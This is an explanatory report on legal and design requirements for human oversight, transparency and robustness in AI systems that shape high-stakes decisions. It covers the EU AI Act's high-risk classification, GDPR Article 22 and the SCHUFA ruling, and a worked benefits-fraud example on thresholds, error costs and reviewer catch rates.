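# Human oversight, transparency and robustness in AI systems that influence high-stakes decisions

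## The three requirements and the design decisions behind them

Banks, hospitals, employers and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who gets a loan, a diagnosis, a job interview or a benefit payment. Laws and technical standards increasingly require human oversight, transparency and robustness in these systems. Human oversight means that people supervise the system, transparency means that those who work with it or live with its results can understand it, and robustness means that it keeps working when conditions change. In the European Union, the 2024 AI Act makes these requirements legal duties, and its rules for high-risk systems start to apply in December 2027. Whether an organisation can meet them depends largely on much earlier decisions about data, how much the system does alone and how many errors to accept.

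### Influence without a decision

Many of these systems leave the formal decision to a person, but the AI Act still covers them. Its definition of an AI system, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes machines that generate "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" that can influence their surroundings.

The influence takes several forms. A credit score rates an applicant, and the lender sets the cut-off. CV-sorting software, one of the examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, can rank applicants, so a recruiter with time for twenty files reads the top twenty. An alert draws attention to one case among many. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that marks suspect regions on head CT scans and gives the probability of a bleed, while a radiologist or emergency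 doctor makes the diagnosis. A recommendation names the action to take. A system can also draft text, such as a radiology report, and the doctor then has to notice what the draft leaves out.

In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered how much influence amounts to a decision. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the contractual decisions. The Court held that the agency's scoring was itself an automated decision under data protection law, provided the client draws strongly on the score. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal commentary, attributes that result to the German court's description of the facts, which said that an insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The ruling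 therefore applies only to scores that clients draw on strongly. A person's formal presence at the end of the process shows little about who makes the decision unless we also know how often that person departs from the score.

A decision is high-stakes when a mistake can seriously harm someone's health, safety, liberty, livelihood or legal rights. The term refers to how severe the harm is, not how often it occurs. The AI Act defines risk as a combination of the two. In the Act, "high-risk AI system" is a legal category with its own tests, and it depends on the system's intended use.

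### The benefits example

In a hypothetical case, a public agency receives 100,000 benefit claims a year, of which 5,000 are invalid. A model scores each claim and flags those above a threshold. A caseworker may stop payment on a flagged claim, and the agency pays the rest. A flag on a valid claim is a false positive, and an invalid claim without a flag is a false negative. The agency is considering two thresholds.

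| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged | 13,500 | 3,450 |
| Invalid claims flagged (correct flags) | 4,000 | 2,500 |
| Valid claims flagged (false positives) | 9,500 | 950 |
| Invalid claims not flagged (false negatives) | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Share of flags that are right | 30% | 72% |

Seven in ten of Setting A's flags are wrong, even though it finds four in five invalid claims and flags only one valid claim in ten. This is because valid claims outnumber invalid ones by nineteen to one. Setting A correctly flags 4,000 of the 5,000 invalid claims, but it also flags 9,500 of the 95,000 valid ones. Any system that looks for something rare has the same problem.

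Setting B raises the share of correct flags to 72% and flags 8,550 fewer people with valid claims, but it also lets 1,500 more invalid claims through. With the same model and data, moving the threshold can only reduce one type of error by increasing the other. In this set-up, a false positive harms the claimant only if a caseworker follows the flag and stops the payment.

### Chance and ignorance

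Some of the model's errors come from chance in the outcome itself, which is called aleatory uncertainty. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) illustrates it with the toss of a fair coin. If thirty of a hundred claims with identical entries in the agency's files turn out to be invalid, a model that gives each claim a 30% score is calibrated, meaning its scores match the rate in the group, but it cannot identify which thirty are invalid.

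The agency may also have no idea how well the model scores new cases, such as people in a new kind of work or claims that arrive after a change in the benefit rules. This is a different problem, called epistemic uncertainty, and it comes from a lack of data. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* describes it as tending toward zero as the sample grows, but that holds only if the new data come from the cases in question. Another million claims from before the rule change would not help the agency judge how well the model scores claims made after it.

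The line between luck and missing information depends on the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the full physical state of a coin could predict the toss better than chance. In the same way, payroll records might separate some of the thirty invalid claims from the seventy valid ones, and what had looked like luck would turn out to be missing information. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) adds a doubt about the frame, meaning the variables and categories that the analyst chose. If the agency's records marked a claim as invalid whenever a caseworker had stopped payment, the model would predict caseworkers' habits. This doubt is also a form of ignorance, but collecting more of the same data does not reduce it.

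To reduce errors due to chance, a caseworker needs information that the model lacked, for instance from a call to the claimant. Rereading the same file will not help. Without new information, the agency has to accept some rate of error. To reduce errors due to ignorance, the agency can test the model on new sorts of claim, monitor the results and pass unfamiliar cases to a person. An ordinary score doesn't show which cases are unfamiliar, because a claim unlike any in the data can get the same 30% as a familiar one.

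### What the requirements mean

Two organisations usually share the work of meeting the requirements. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer uses it in its own work, as the benefits agency does. In the EU's AI Act, *Article 14* covers human oversight, *Article 13* covers transparency, and *Article 15* covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

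Human oversight means all the arrangements by which people monitor a system and step in to reduce harm. It includes more than the work of a reviewer, who checks individual outputs and can accept or reject them. In the CT-scan example of Gaube and colleagues, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses and safety officers watch whether the tool's performance drifts over months. Under their working definition, oversight is a deliberate activity by people assigned and trained to do it, and it is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. By that measure, an agency whose caseworkers sign off on every stopped payment would still have to show that fewer people wrongly lose money.

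Transparency means giving operators, affected people and inspectors the information each needs about the system and its outputs. A caseworker needs the grounds for a flag and how often such flags are wrong, a claimant needs enough to contest the decision, and an inspector needs logs and test results. In the SCHUFA case, the agency told the applicant her score and, in broad terms, how it was calculated, but withheld the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. The German court saw a gap in protection, because if only the lender counted as the decision-maker, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score and the lender would lack the information to explain it.

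Robustness is the ability to keep performing acceptably under errors, unusual inputs, attack and changed conditions, so accuracy on last year's claims is only part of it. Article 15 also deals with feedback loops, in which a system's outputs shape the data that the provider later uses to update it. If the benefits agency investigates only flagged claims, the invalid claims in its records will mostly be of the kinds the model already detects, and updating the model on those records will make it even worse at detecting other kinds.

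Each of the three requirements works poorly without the others. Gaube and colleagues argue that a person can intervene only if they have both the understanding to recognise that action is needed and the control to carry it out. A caseworker in setting A who sees only the word "flagged" can let a payment go ahead but cannot tell the 4,000 correct flags from the 9,500 wrong ones. Conversely, some staff can see a mistake but lack the authority to correct it. They carry responsibility for harm they cannot prevent, and the organisation wrongly believes it has control.

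Good information does not make up for a system that fails often. Suppose caseworkers recognise four of every five wrong flags. They would still stop 1,900 valid payments a year in setting A, against 190 in setting B, and that rate would be harder to keep up in setting A, with four times as many flags to check. They would also never see the invalid claims that the model missed. Under Article 14, human oversight is meant in particular to reduce the risks that persist after the provider has met the other requirements.

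Transparency also depends on robustness. The instructions for use required by Article 13 must state the accuracy and robustness the provider has tested, and any known circumstances that could change them. Once the claims the system assesses change, those figures mislead the people who rely on them. People need records to notice the change. They have to compare this year's flags with what investigations found, and caseworkers' overrides, their decisions to reject the system's recommendations, are part of the evidence. Under the Commission's text of *Article 9*, on risk management, providers must consider how the requirements interact when they choose protective measures.

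### From control rooms to the AI Act

Engineers faced the problem of human supervision long before machine learning. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, studied industrial process control and warned that automation may "expand rather than eliminate problems with the human operator". *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates one of Bainbridge's ironies, in which a company installs an automatic controller because it does the job more reliably or cheaply than the operator, and then asks the operator to monitor it.

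Data protection law focuses on the rights of the affected person. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the CJEU interpreted in the SCHUFA case, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

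In 2019 these concerns became general principles for AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, recognised human oversight in its AI Principles, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*. Also in 2019, an expert group set up by the European Commission published ethics guidelines whose seven requirements include human oversight, technical robustness and transparency. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act*, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

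Six of its articles matter most here. Besides those already introduced, the Commission's texts of *Article 10* and *Article 12* cover data and record-keeping.

| Article | Subject | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9 | Risk management | Identify, estimate and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, through design where feasible, until the remaining risk is acceptable |
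| Article 10 | Data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, state what the data are supposed to measure, and check them for bias |
| Article 12 | Record-keeping | Build in automatic logs that make the system's operation traceable |
| Article 13 | Transparency | Enable deployers to interpret the output, and supply instructions with the system's limits, tested performance and oversight measures |
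| Article 14 | Human oversight | Enable people to understand the system's limits, resist over-reliance, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system |
| Article 15 | Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of each and hold it throughout the system's life, despite errors and attacks |

*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) splits Articles 9 to 15 into 87 requirements, which four raters sorted. Only 27 directly address a risk specific to AI, such as biased data; the other 60 prescribe processes or documents. Eleven of the 27 are in Article 10 and eight are in Article 14. The counts are approximate, since all four raters were AI specialists at one institution and they agreed least about which requirements belonged among the 27. The paper also finds that the requirements do not explicitly address distribution shift,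 a difference between the cases a system was built on and the cases it meets in use. Article 15 comes close by requiring consistent performance over the system's life, as does Article 10 by requiring data that fit the setting of use, but a provider has to connect these requirements to distribution shift under its general duty to identify foreseeable risks.

These articles do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already in use before its date is exempt until its design changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, this exemption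 ends on 2 August 2030. If the invented agency had put its model into service in 2026 and left its design unchanged, these articles would not bind it until August 2030, although the GDPR would apply throughout.

### Data, autonomy and acceptable risk

Long before a reviewer opens a case, three design decisions have narrowed what that reviewer can achieve.

- **Data:** this choice fixes which cases the system has examples of and what its output measures.
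- **Autonomy:** this choice fixes which outputs take effect without a person's decision, and so where a reviewer can still prevent harm.
- **Acceptable risk:** this choice fixes how many errors of each sort the organisation will tolerate, and with them the threshold and the reviewers' workload.

In the benefits example, a model built without payroll records cannot show a caseworker a discrepancy in someone's pay, however well the screen explains the flag. Because the agency pays unflagged claims automatically, its caseworkers have no chance to catch a false negative. The threshold determines whether they have 13,500 files to review or 3,450. An agency with enough staff to examine 4,000 files properly in a year could use setting B. With setting A, it would need more than three times as many caseworkers, or most flags would get only a cursory review.

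## Finding out which rules apply to a system

An organisation has to know which rules bind it before it settles on a threshold or hires reviewers. Four questions, taken in order, give most of the answer:

1. What does the provider intend the system to do?
2. Does the law list that use?
3. How much does the output shape the decision about a person?
4. Who is the provider, and who is the deployer?

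This order of questions suits the AI Act, where the intended use decides most cases and influence matters mainly for the exceptions. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the area of use matters much less, and almost everything depends on how the organisation makes its decisions in practice. An organisation therefore has to work through the questions separately for each law.

### What the provider intends

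The most detailed guidance on these questions for the AI Act is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. It is not binding, since only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively, and it may still change. The consultation on it closed on 23 June, according to the law firm William Fry's briefing *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. *Draft high-risk guidelines*, from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, gives the end of 2026 as the target for a final version. The official developments that Uuk (2026) listed on 24 November in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* do not include a final version.

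To fall under the AI Act, a system must first meet the Act's definition of an AI system, and not all decision-making software does. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such condition, so a simple program that rejects applications by a fixed formula can be outside the AI Act and still be subject to data protection law.

The intended purpose is the use that the provider describes in the instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation. The provider has to assess it before supplying the system, so a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it. If a provider presents a general-purpose assistant as suitable for almost any office task and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. Terms of service that forbid using the assistant to assess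 benefit claims do not exclude that use if the sales brochure shows the assistant assessing them.

### The two routes to high-risk status

Under Article 6 of the AI Act, a system can be classified as high-risk either through product safety law or through the list of uses in Annex III.

On the product route, a system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a product covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one. Second, that product must need a conformity assessment by an outside body. The head-CT tool described earlier would normally take this route, because diagnostic software is a medical device and most of it needs an outside assessment.

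The European Union redefined "safety component" in its July 2026 amendment. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Functions that serve only convenience, efficiency or performance do not qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. For example, a feature that makes a scanner quicker to operate would not qualify as long as its failure could not harm patients.

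Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system used in one of these areas is not automatically high-risk, so the provider has to check whether the annex lists its specific use. The list is exhaustive, although the Commission can amend it.

Small differences in use can decide the matter, as several examples from the European Commission show:

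- A system that assesses whether a person qualifies for unemployment benefit is high-risk. One that only works out which office should handle the application is not.
- Credit scoring of people is high-risk, but assessing a company's credit from its balance sheet is not.
- A contractor that assesses benefit claims on an authority's behalf is in the same position as the authority.
- Tax remission falls outside the entry on public benefits, even though it may support someone financially.

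Fraud detection shows why a provider should read the exact entry. The entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud, but the entry on public benefits has no such exception, and the draft classes systems that flag possibly fraudulent benefit applications as high-risk. A company that sells similar software to banks and welfare agencies could therefore face different duties for each use.

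High-risk status doesn't make a use lawful. The deployer still needs a basis for the use in data protection law and in the law that governs its work.

### When a listed use is exempt

Human involvement does not change a system's purpose, so it does not affect whether Annex III covers the use. Many providers would like to claim an exemption because their system only helps a person who decides, but the European Commission rejects this as a general argument. The Act requires high-risk systems to have human oversight, so adding it does not exempt them.

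Article 6(3) exempts some systems with a listed use, on the grounds that they do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. To qualify, a system has to fit at least one of four descriptions. The examples in this table come from the draft.

| Exception | Fits | Does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Rating documents as "useful" or "less useful" to the assessor |
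| Improving the result of finished human work | Pointing out contradictions in a completed decision | Offering a substantially different solution |
| Detecting decision patterns or departures from them | Comparing completed eligibility checks with earlier ones for quality control | Deriving criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| Preparatory task | Finding the legal provisions a caseworker may need | Recommending an outcome in the individual case |

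The exception for decision patterns allows a system the most influence. The system may flag that a completed assessment departs from earlier practice, and an official may then change the assessment, but only after properly reviewing both the discrepancy and the original evidence.

The European Commission wants all four exceptions read narrowly, because they depart from rules that protect fundamental rights. It is less clear how narrowly. According to the draft, a system that meets one condition needs no separate assessment of its risk. But the draft also requires providers to interpret each condition in light of the general idea that the system must not materially influence the outcome. A cautious provider would have to show both that its system meets a condition and that it does not materially influence the outcome.

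Two chatbots in the draft show the difference between exempt and high-risk systems. One answers a caseworker's factual questions about an application for healthcare benefits, such as how old the applicant is, and is exempt. The other answers legal questions specific to the applicant's case and is high-risk because its answers materially influence the caseworker's decision on eligibility, even though the caseworker remains responsible for that decision.

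Another example is harder to reconcile with a narrow reading. The draft exempts a system that summarises medical reports for a caseworker who will grant or deny benefits, because the caseworker must review the relevant information in the reports. But a summary can leave out a decisive finding, and a caseworker with a long queue may not open the report. The exemption therefore depends on caseworkers reviewing the reports, which the provider does not control. A provider relying on this example would benefit from finding out how caseworkers use the summaries.

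#### Profiling

The exceptions never apply to systems that profile people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their economic situation, reliability or likely behaviour. Predicting what people will do is profiling, but grouping them by age or height may not be. The rule also protects people other than the applicant. In one European Commission example, a tool that checks recruitment decisions for inconsistency loses its exemption because it evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

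This rule probably settles more cases than the four descriptions do. Systems that score people for credit, jobs or benefits almost always evaluate something personal about them, and once a provider finds that its system profiles people, it doesn't need to check the descriptions.

#### Linked and agentic systems

A provider might try to split a system into modules that are each too minor to fall under the rules. Suppose one module extracts income figures from benefit claims, another compares them with a tax register, and a third orders the claims by the size of the discrepancy. Taken alone, the extraction module might look exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task. Under the draft, if the modules' joint outputs materially influence individual decisions, the provider has to assess them as one system, and the extraction module loses its exemption.

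The same applies to agentic systems, in which AI components carry out linked actions with some independence. A function keeps its exemption only if it is separable and does not structure or feed into outputs that materially influence a case. The provider therefore has to know where each output goes, which is difficult when a deployer connects tools from several suppliers.

#### Who checks the claim

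Providers judge for themselves whether an exception applies. They must document the assessment before supplying the system, and they must register the system in an EU database. The EU's July amendment simplified registration but kept it so that authorities and the public can trace exempt systems. Authorities can ask for the assessment, order corrections and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

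The European Commission also encourages deployers to check the database before they buy. An entry there shows that the supplier has claimed an exemption, but not whether any authority has agreed. A deployer that bases its procedures on an unfounded exemption may later find that it lacks the logs, instructions and oversight measures that the Act requires.

### Who is provider and who is deployer

The provider has most of the duties for a high-risk system, so an organisation's duties depend as much on its role as on the system's classification. An organisation that commissions a system for its own work and puts it into use under its own name is both provider and deployer.

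A deployer can also become a provider without planning to. The European Commission lists three ways under Article 25:

- putting its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in use;
- substantially modifying a high-risk system that remains high-risk;
- changing the purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

A change of purpose is the easiest case to overlook. If a housing office buys a general writing assistant and instructs it to rank applicants for social housing, the office has created a high-risk system and must supply the risk management, test results and oversight measures itself.

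In principle, the original provider has to help the new one. Under the European Union's July amendment, this help includes, where relevant, enough technical documentation to assess compliance, an explanation of known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. The original provider owes none of this if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The housing office should therefore read the supplier's terms before it writes the first instruction, because it could take on all the duties of a provider while knowing little about how the model behaves.

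Some deployers must also assess how a system listed in Annex III would affect fundamental rights before they start using it. The Commission has drafted a template for this assessment, and Uuk reports that the template will become compulsory once it is final. The draft is open for comment until 15 January 2027.

### Decisions based solely on automated processing

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation might be tempted to avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the system produces and then arguing that a person decided.

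The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, said in guidelines revised in 2018 that organisations cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. A reviewer has to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Courts have also had to rule on token involvement. Affected people still face a considerable burden, because they can't easily tell from a signature on the file how well the reviewer examined the case.

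In the SCHUFA judgment, C-634/21, the CJEU closed a different gap by treating the credit score itself as the decision. The credit agency had therefore already made the decision, by wholly automated means, before anyone at the bank opened the file. A bank employee who merely passed on the result could not turn it into a human decision. The Court left the German court to examine whether national law validly permitted such scoring under one of the exceptions to Article 22.

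The judgment covers only scores that lenders draw on strongly. Under the AI Act, a system that scores people's creditworthiness is high-risk however much lenders rely on the score, because Annex III lists that use and the scoring involves profiling.

Whether a rule covers "solely automated" decisions or systems "materially influencing" decisions affects an organisation's incentives for human review. Under a "solely automated" test, adding a reviewer can take a system outside the rule, and even a token reviewer will do so unless someone looks closely at how the reviews work. A "materially influencing" test still covers the system after a reviewer is added, as long as the output affects the substance of the decision. The drawback of this broader test is that it also covers organisations whose reviewers do the job well. The "solely automated" test at least gives organisations a reason to make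 review genuine, provided that the enforcing authority asks for proof.

### Tests of influence in other countries

Legislators elsewhere differ on which systems their rules cover. They have also often amended and postponed these rules, so each description here gives the date of the text it refers to, and an organisation should check the current official version before relying on a description.

The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 kept the concept of a solely automated decision and defined it as one taken with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act also relaxed the general restriction on solely automated decisions but kept stricter conditions for those that use sensitive data, such as health records. In other cases, an organisation may automate significant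 decisions if it informs people, lets them make representations and contest the result, and provides human intervention on request.

California's privacy regulations, approved in September 2025, take the same approach more concretely. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Human review takes a business outside the rules only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. Businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions have until January 2027 to comply. The state's separate employment regulations, in force since October 2025, are broader and include systems that only facilitate a human decision about a job.

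Office of Management and Budget memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, defines high-impact AI for US federal agencies. AI is high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, safety or access to government services. This test is broader than one limited to decisions based "solely" on AI output, since a person may also contribute to the decision. It is narrower than a test of material influence, because an output can affect a decision without being its principal basis.

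Colorado's 2024 AI law set a lower threshold, covering systems that make a consequential decision or are a "substantial factor" in one. An output could be a substantial factor if it assisted in the decision and was capable of altering the outcome. In 2025 the legislature postponed the law to 30 June 2026, and proposals to replace it followed. The 2024 wording is therefore useful as a comparison, but not as a basis for a company's planning.

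South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is closer to the EU's list. It defines high-impact AI by its possible effect on life, safety and basic rights in specified fields, including loan screening, hiring and decisions on eligibility for public services. A company must check in advance whether its system is high-impact, and can ask the science ministry to confirm.

### The benefits example

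If the invented agency is in the EU and had its model built to run under its own name, it is both provider and deployer. Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits. The European Commission's draft gives an almost identical example, in which a system flags applications with possible irregularities and a caseworker then investigates. The draft classes the system as high-risk because the flag determines who faces scrutiny, delay or a possible refusal.

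None of the exceptions is likely to help the agency. Flagging a claim involves evaluating an individual case, so the task is neither procedural nor preparatory. If the model predicts from personal data how likely someone is to have made an invalid claim, it also profiles them, which rules out every exception. The agency could probably get an exemption for a much simpler tool that returns incomplete forms to claimants, as long as that tool did not feed into the scoring.

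This result is the same under settings A and B. Setting B sends fewer claims to caseworkers, but it does not change the system's purpose.

Whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies depends on how the agency handles each group of claims. It pays unflagged claims (86,500 a year in setting A and 96,550 in setting B) without any human decision. These payments are arguably solely automated decisions with legal effects, even though few claimants would object to them, so the agency would need a law that authorises them.

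For flagged claims, the answer depends mainly on whether the agency's caseworkers take a real part in the decision, because the agency both produces the score and acts on it. If an outside company supplied the scores and the caseworkers drew strongly on them, the company's score could itself count as a decision under the SCHUFA reasoning.

The share of flags that caseworkers follow is useful evidence only when compared with the share that are right. In setting B, a caseworker who made no mistakes would stop payment on 72% of flags. The same rate in setting A would mean 9,720 stopped payments, of which at most 4,000 could concern invalid claims, so at least 5,720 people with valid claims would have lost their money. A 72% stop rate would therefore suggest that caseworkers rely heavily on the flag in setting A, but it is compatible with careful review in setting B.

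## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the risk that remains in a high-risk system to be acceptable. Deciding how good the human reviewers have to be requires a figure for acceptable risk, such as the number of people a year who may wrongly lose a payment.

### Probability and severity

Under the Act, risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* describes the Act as protecting fundamental rights with product safety tools. An engineer can often measure both how frequently a machine guard fails and what injuries follow. The benefits agency can count how often its model flags a valid claim, but severity is harder to measure because three weeks without a payment may be a nuisance to a claimant with savings, while another claimant may lose their home.

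Even the probability depends on what the agency counts. If it stops 500 valid payments a year, that affects about 0.5% of the 95,000 people with valid claims, but in setting B those 500 are at least one in six of all stopped payments. A provider could report whichever figure looked better. Article 9 makes this harder by requiring tests against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider defined beforehand.

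A total can also hide who is harmed. If 9,500 of the people with valid claims were disabled, and 400 of the 500 wrongful stoppages affected them, their risk would be 4.2%, compared with 0.1% for everyone else. Providers have to consider whether a system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups, so the agency may need a separate limit for these groups.

### What Article 9 requires

Under Article 9, the provider must estimate the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from both the intended use and foreseeable misuse. In the benefits example, a foreseeable misuse is a caseworker stopping payments based on the flag alone. The provider then adds any risks discovered once the system is in use, and adopts measures against them.

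The risk that remains after all protective measures (the residual risk) must be acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole. A very low risk of data leaks therefore cannot make up for a high risk of wrongful stoppages.

The European Commission's text of the article puts the measures in order:

1. Eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible.
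2. Where appropriate, control the risks that design cannot eliminate.
3. Give deployers the necessary information and, where appropriate, training.

The agency could reduce risk through design by adding payroll records to the model or moving from setting A to setting B. A caseworker's check before a payment stops is a control, and telling caseworkers that 28% of setting B's flags are wrong is information. According to *Recital 65*, the instructions for use should also cover foreseeable circumstances, including misuse, that may lead to risks. The order of design, control and information matters for human oversight, because a provider may not leave reviewers to deal with errors that it could feasibly have prevented through design.

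Taken literally, the first step goes too far, because the agency could eliminate wrongful stoppages by flagging nothing. That is technically feasible but defeats the purpose of the system. Yet Article 9 does not mention the system's benefits and covers only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas money paid on invalid claims is mainly a loss to the agency. The article leaves open how much weight a provider may give to that loss when deciding how far to reduce the risk to claimants.

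### A draft standard without a number

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have drafted a standard, prEN 18228, to support Article 9. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the May draft, requires providers to set objective criteria for risk acceptability but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Management needs a policy for setting the criteria, and the provider then sets them for individual residual risks and for the overall residual risk.

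The draft defines objective evidence as data that support the existence or truth of something, which people can obtain by observation, measurement or testing. They could use such evidence to check whether a system meets a criterion such as "no more than 500 wrongful stoppages a year, estimated by re-examining a random sample of stopped claims", but not whether it has "a reasonable level of error".

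The approach comes from product safety. The international standard *Medical devices* (ISO 14971, 2019) also requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not prescribe acceptable levels. A general standard can hardly prescribe them, because the tolerable error rate for sorting job applications has no bearing on the tolerable rate for detecting bleeds in the brain.

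The draft's clause on risk control begins with a hierarchy of measures. Article 9 sets their legal order as design, then control, then information. The provider then implements and verifies each measure, evaluates the residual risk and checks that its risk control is complete. It evaluates the overall residual risk only after these steps.

An informative annex, which offers guidance but adds no requirements, covers differences in how fundamental rights are protected and how to set criteria for acceptable interferences with them. This implies that some interferences can be acceptable. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites a finding by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that no other standard under the EU's common framework for product law has to integrate fundamental rights in this way. The organisations that assess products for conformity have little experience of judging risks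 to these rights.

The draft may still change. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *AI Risk Management* gives 30 March 2027 as the planned publication date, eight months before the rules for Annex III systems start to apply. If the standard is harmonised, providers who follow it will be presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. But it doesn't specify an acceptable level of risk, so following it would show that a provider used a proper process to set its limit, not that the limit was low enough.

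### When to act on a probability

The severity of possible harms affects a decision by changing the threshold at which someone acts. Let p be the probability that a claim is invalid, C1 the harm of stopping payment on a valid claim, and C2 the harm of paying an invalid one.

- If the agency stops the payment, it does harm only if the claim is valid. The expected harm is (1 − p) × C1.
- If the agency pays, it does harm only if the claim is invalid. The expected harm is p × C2.

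Stopping is the less harmful choice when (1 − p) × C1 is smaller than p × C2. Rearranging gives the threshold:

**p > C1 / (C1 + C2)**

If wrongly stopping a benefit is as bad as wrongly paying one, the agency should stop a payment once the claim is more likely invalid than valid. If wrongly stopping a benefit is nine times as bad, the agency should stop a payment only once the probability that the claim is invalid exceeds 9 / (9 + 1), or 0.9. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms, so the agency doesn't have to estimate their absolute size.

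On average, flags don't reach that level in either setting, as only 30% are right in setting A and 72% in setting B. A caseworker therefore needs further evidence before stopping a typical flagged payment. Stopping every flagged payment automatically would do more harm than having no checks. If a wrongly paid claim counts as one unit of harm and a wrongful stoppage as nine, paying everyone causes 5,000 units a year. Automatic stoppage would cause 11,050 units in setting B (from 950 wrongful stoppages and 2,500 wrongly paid claims that go unflagged) and 86,500 in setting A.

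A flag only starts a review, so its threshold can be lower than the threshold for stopping a payment. Setting A flags 10,050 more claims than setting B, and 1,500 of these, or 15%, are invalid. By the same formula, and assuming reviewers make no mistakes, flagging the extra claims is worthwhile only if a needless review does less than about 18% of the harm of a wrong payment, and reviewer mistakes would lower that limit.

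The formula depends on calibrated scores, because a stated 0.9 that means 0.7 would lead the agency to stop too many payments. It also uses one ratio for everybody, although the harm of a stopped payment differs widely between claimants. Courts weigh similar factors in negligence cases, including the likelihood and severity of harm and the cost of precautions, but rarely with algebraic precision. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) describes the usual aim as avoiding an obvious disproportion between a risk and the precautions against it. The agency's ratio is also best treated as a rough guide. If changing the ratio from nine to seven would change the decision, the agency should not rely on the calculation alone.

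### The catch rate a limit requires

Suppose the agency decides that it may wrongly stop at most 500 valid payments a year. Its caseworkers then have to correct enough wrong flags to stay within that limit. The catch rate is the share of the system's wrong outputs that reviewers correct. Here it covers only wrong flags, because nobody reviews the claims that the model does not flag. The required catch rate is 1 − (limit ÷ number of wrong flags a year).

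| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags a year | 9,500 | 950 |
| Wrongful stoppages allowed | 500 | 500 |
| Wrong flags reviewers must catch | 9,000 | 450 |
| Required catch rate | 94.7% | 47.4% |
| Invalid claims paid without a flag | 1,000 | 2,500 |

In setting A, reviewers are allowed to miss about one in 19 wrong flags, while in setting B they are allowed to miss more than half. However, the agency pays 1,500 more invalid claims each year in setting B. By choosing a setting, the agency decides what share of wrong flags reviewers must catch, before it hires any caseworkers. If it knows what share reviewers catch in experiments, it can also tell in advance whether a setting is realistic.

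Reviewers could meet the requirement by rejecting every flag. Their catch rate would be 100%, but the system would be useless. The agency therefore needs a second criterion that limits the share of correct flags reviewers reject.

It also needs a margin. If the claims changed and setting B produced 1,900 wrong flags instead of 950, the required catch rate would rise from 47.4% to 73.7% with no change in the limit or the threshold. Caseworkers who had met the requirement might then fall short of it, even if they worked as well as before.

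### Ways of setting the limit

Safety practice has several methods for setting a limit such as 500, and they can give different results for the same system.

#### As low as reasonably practicable

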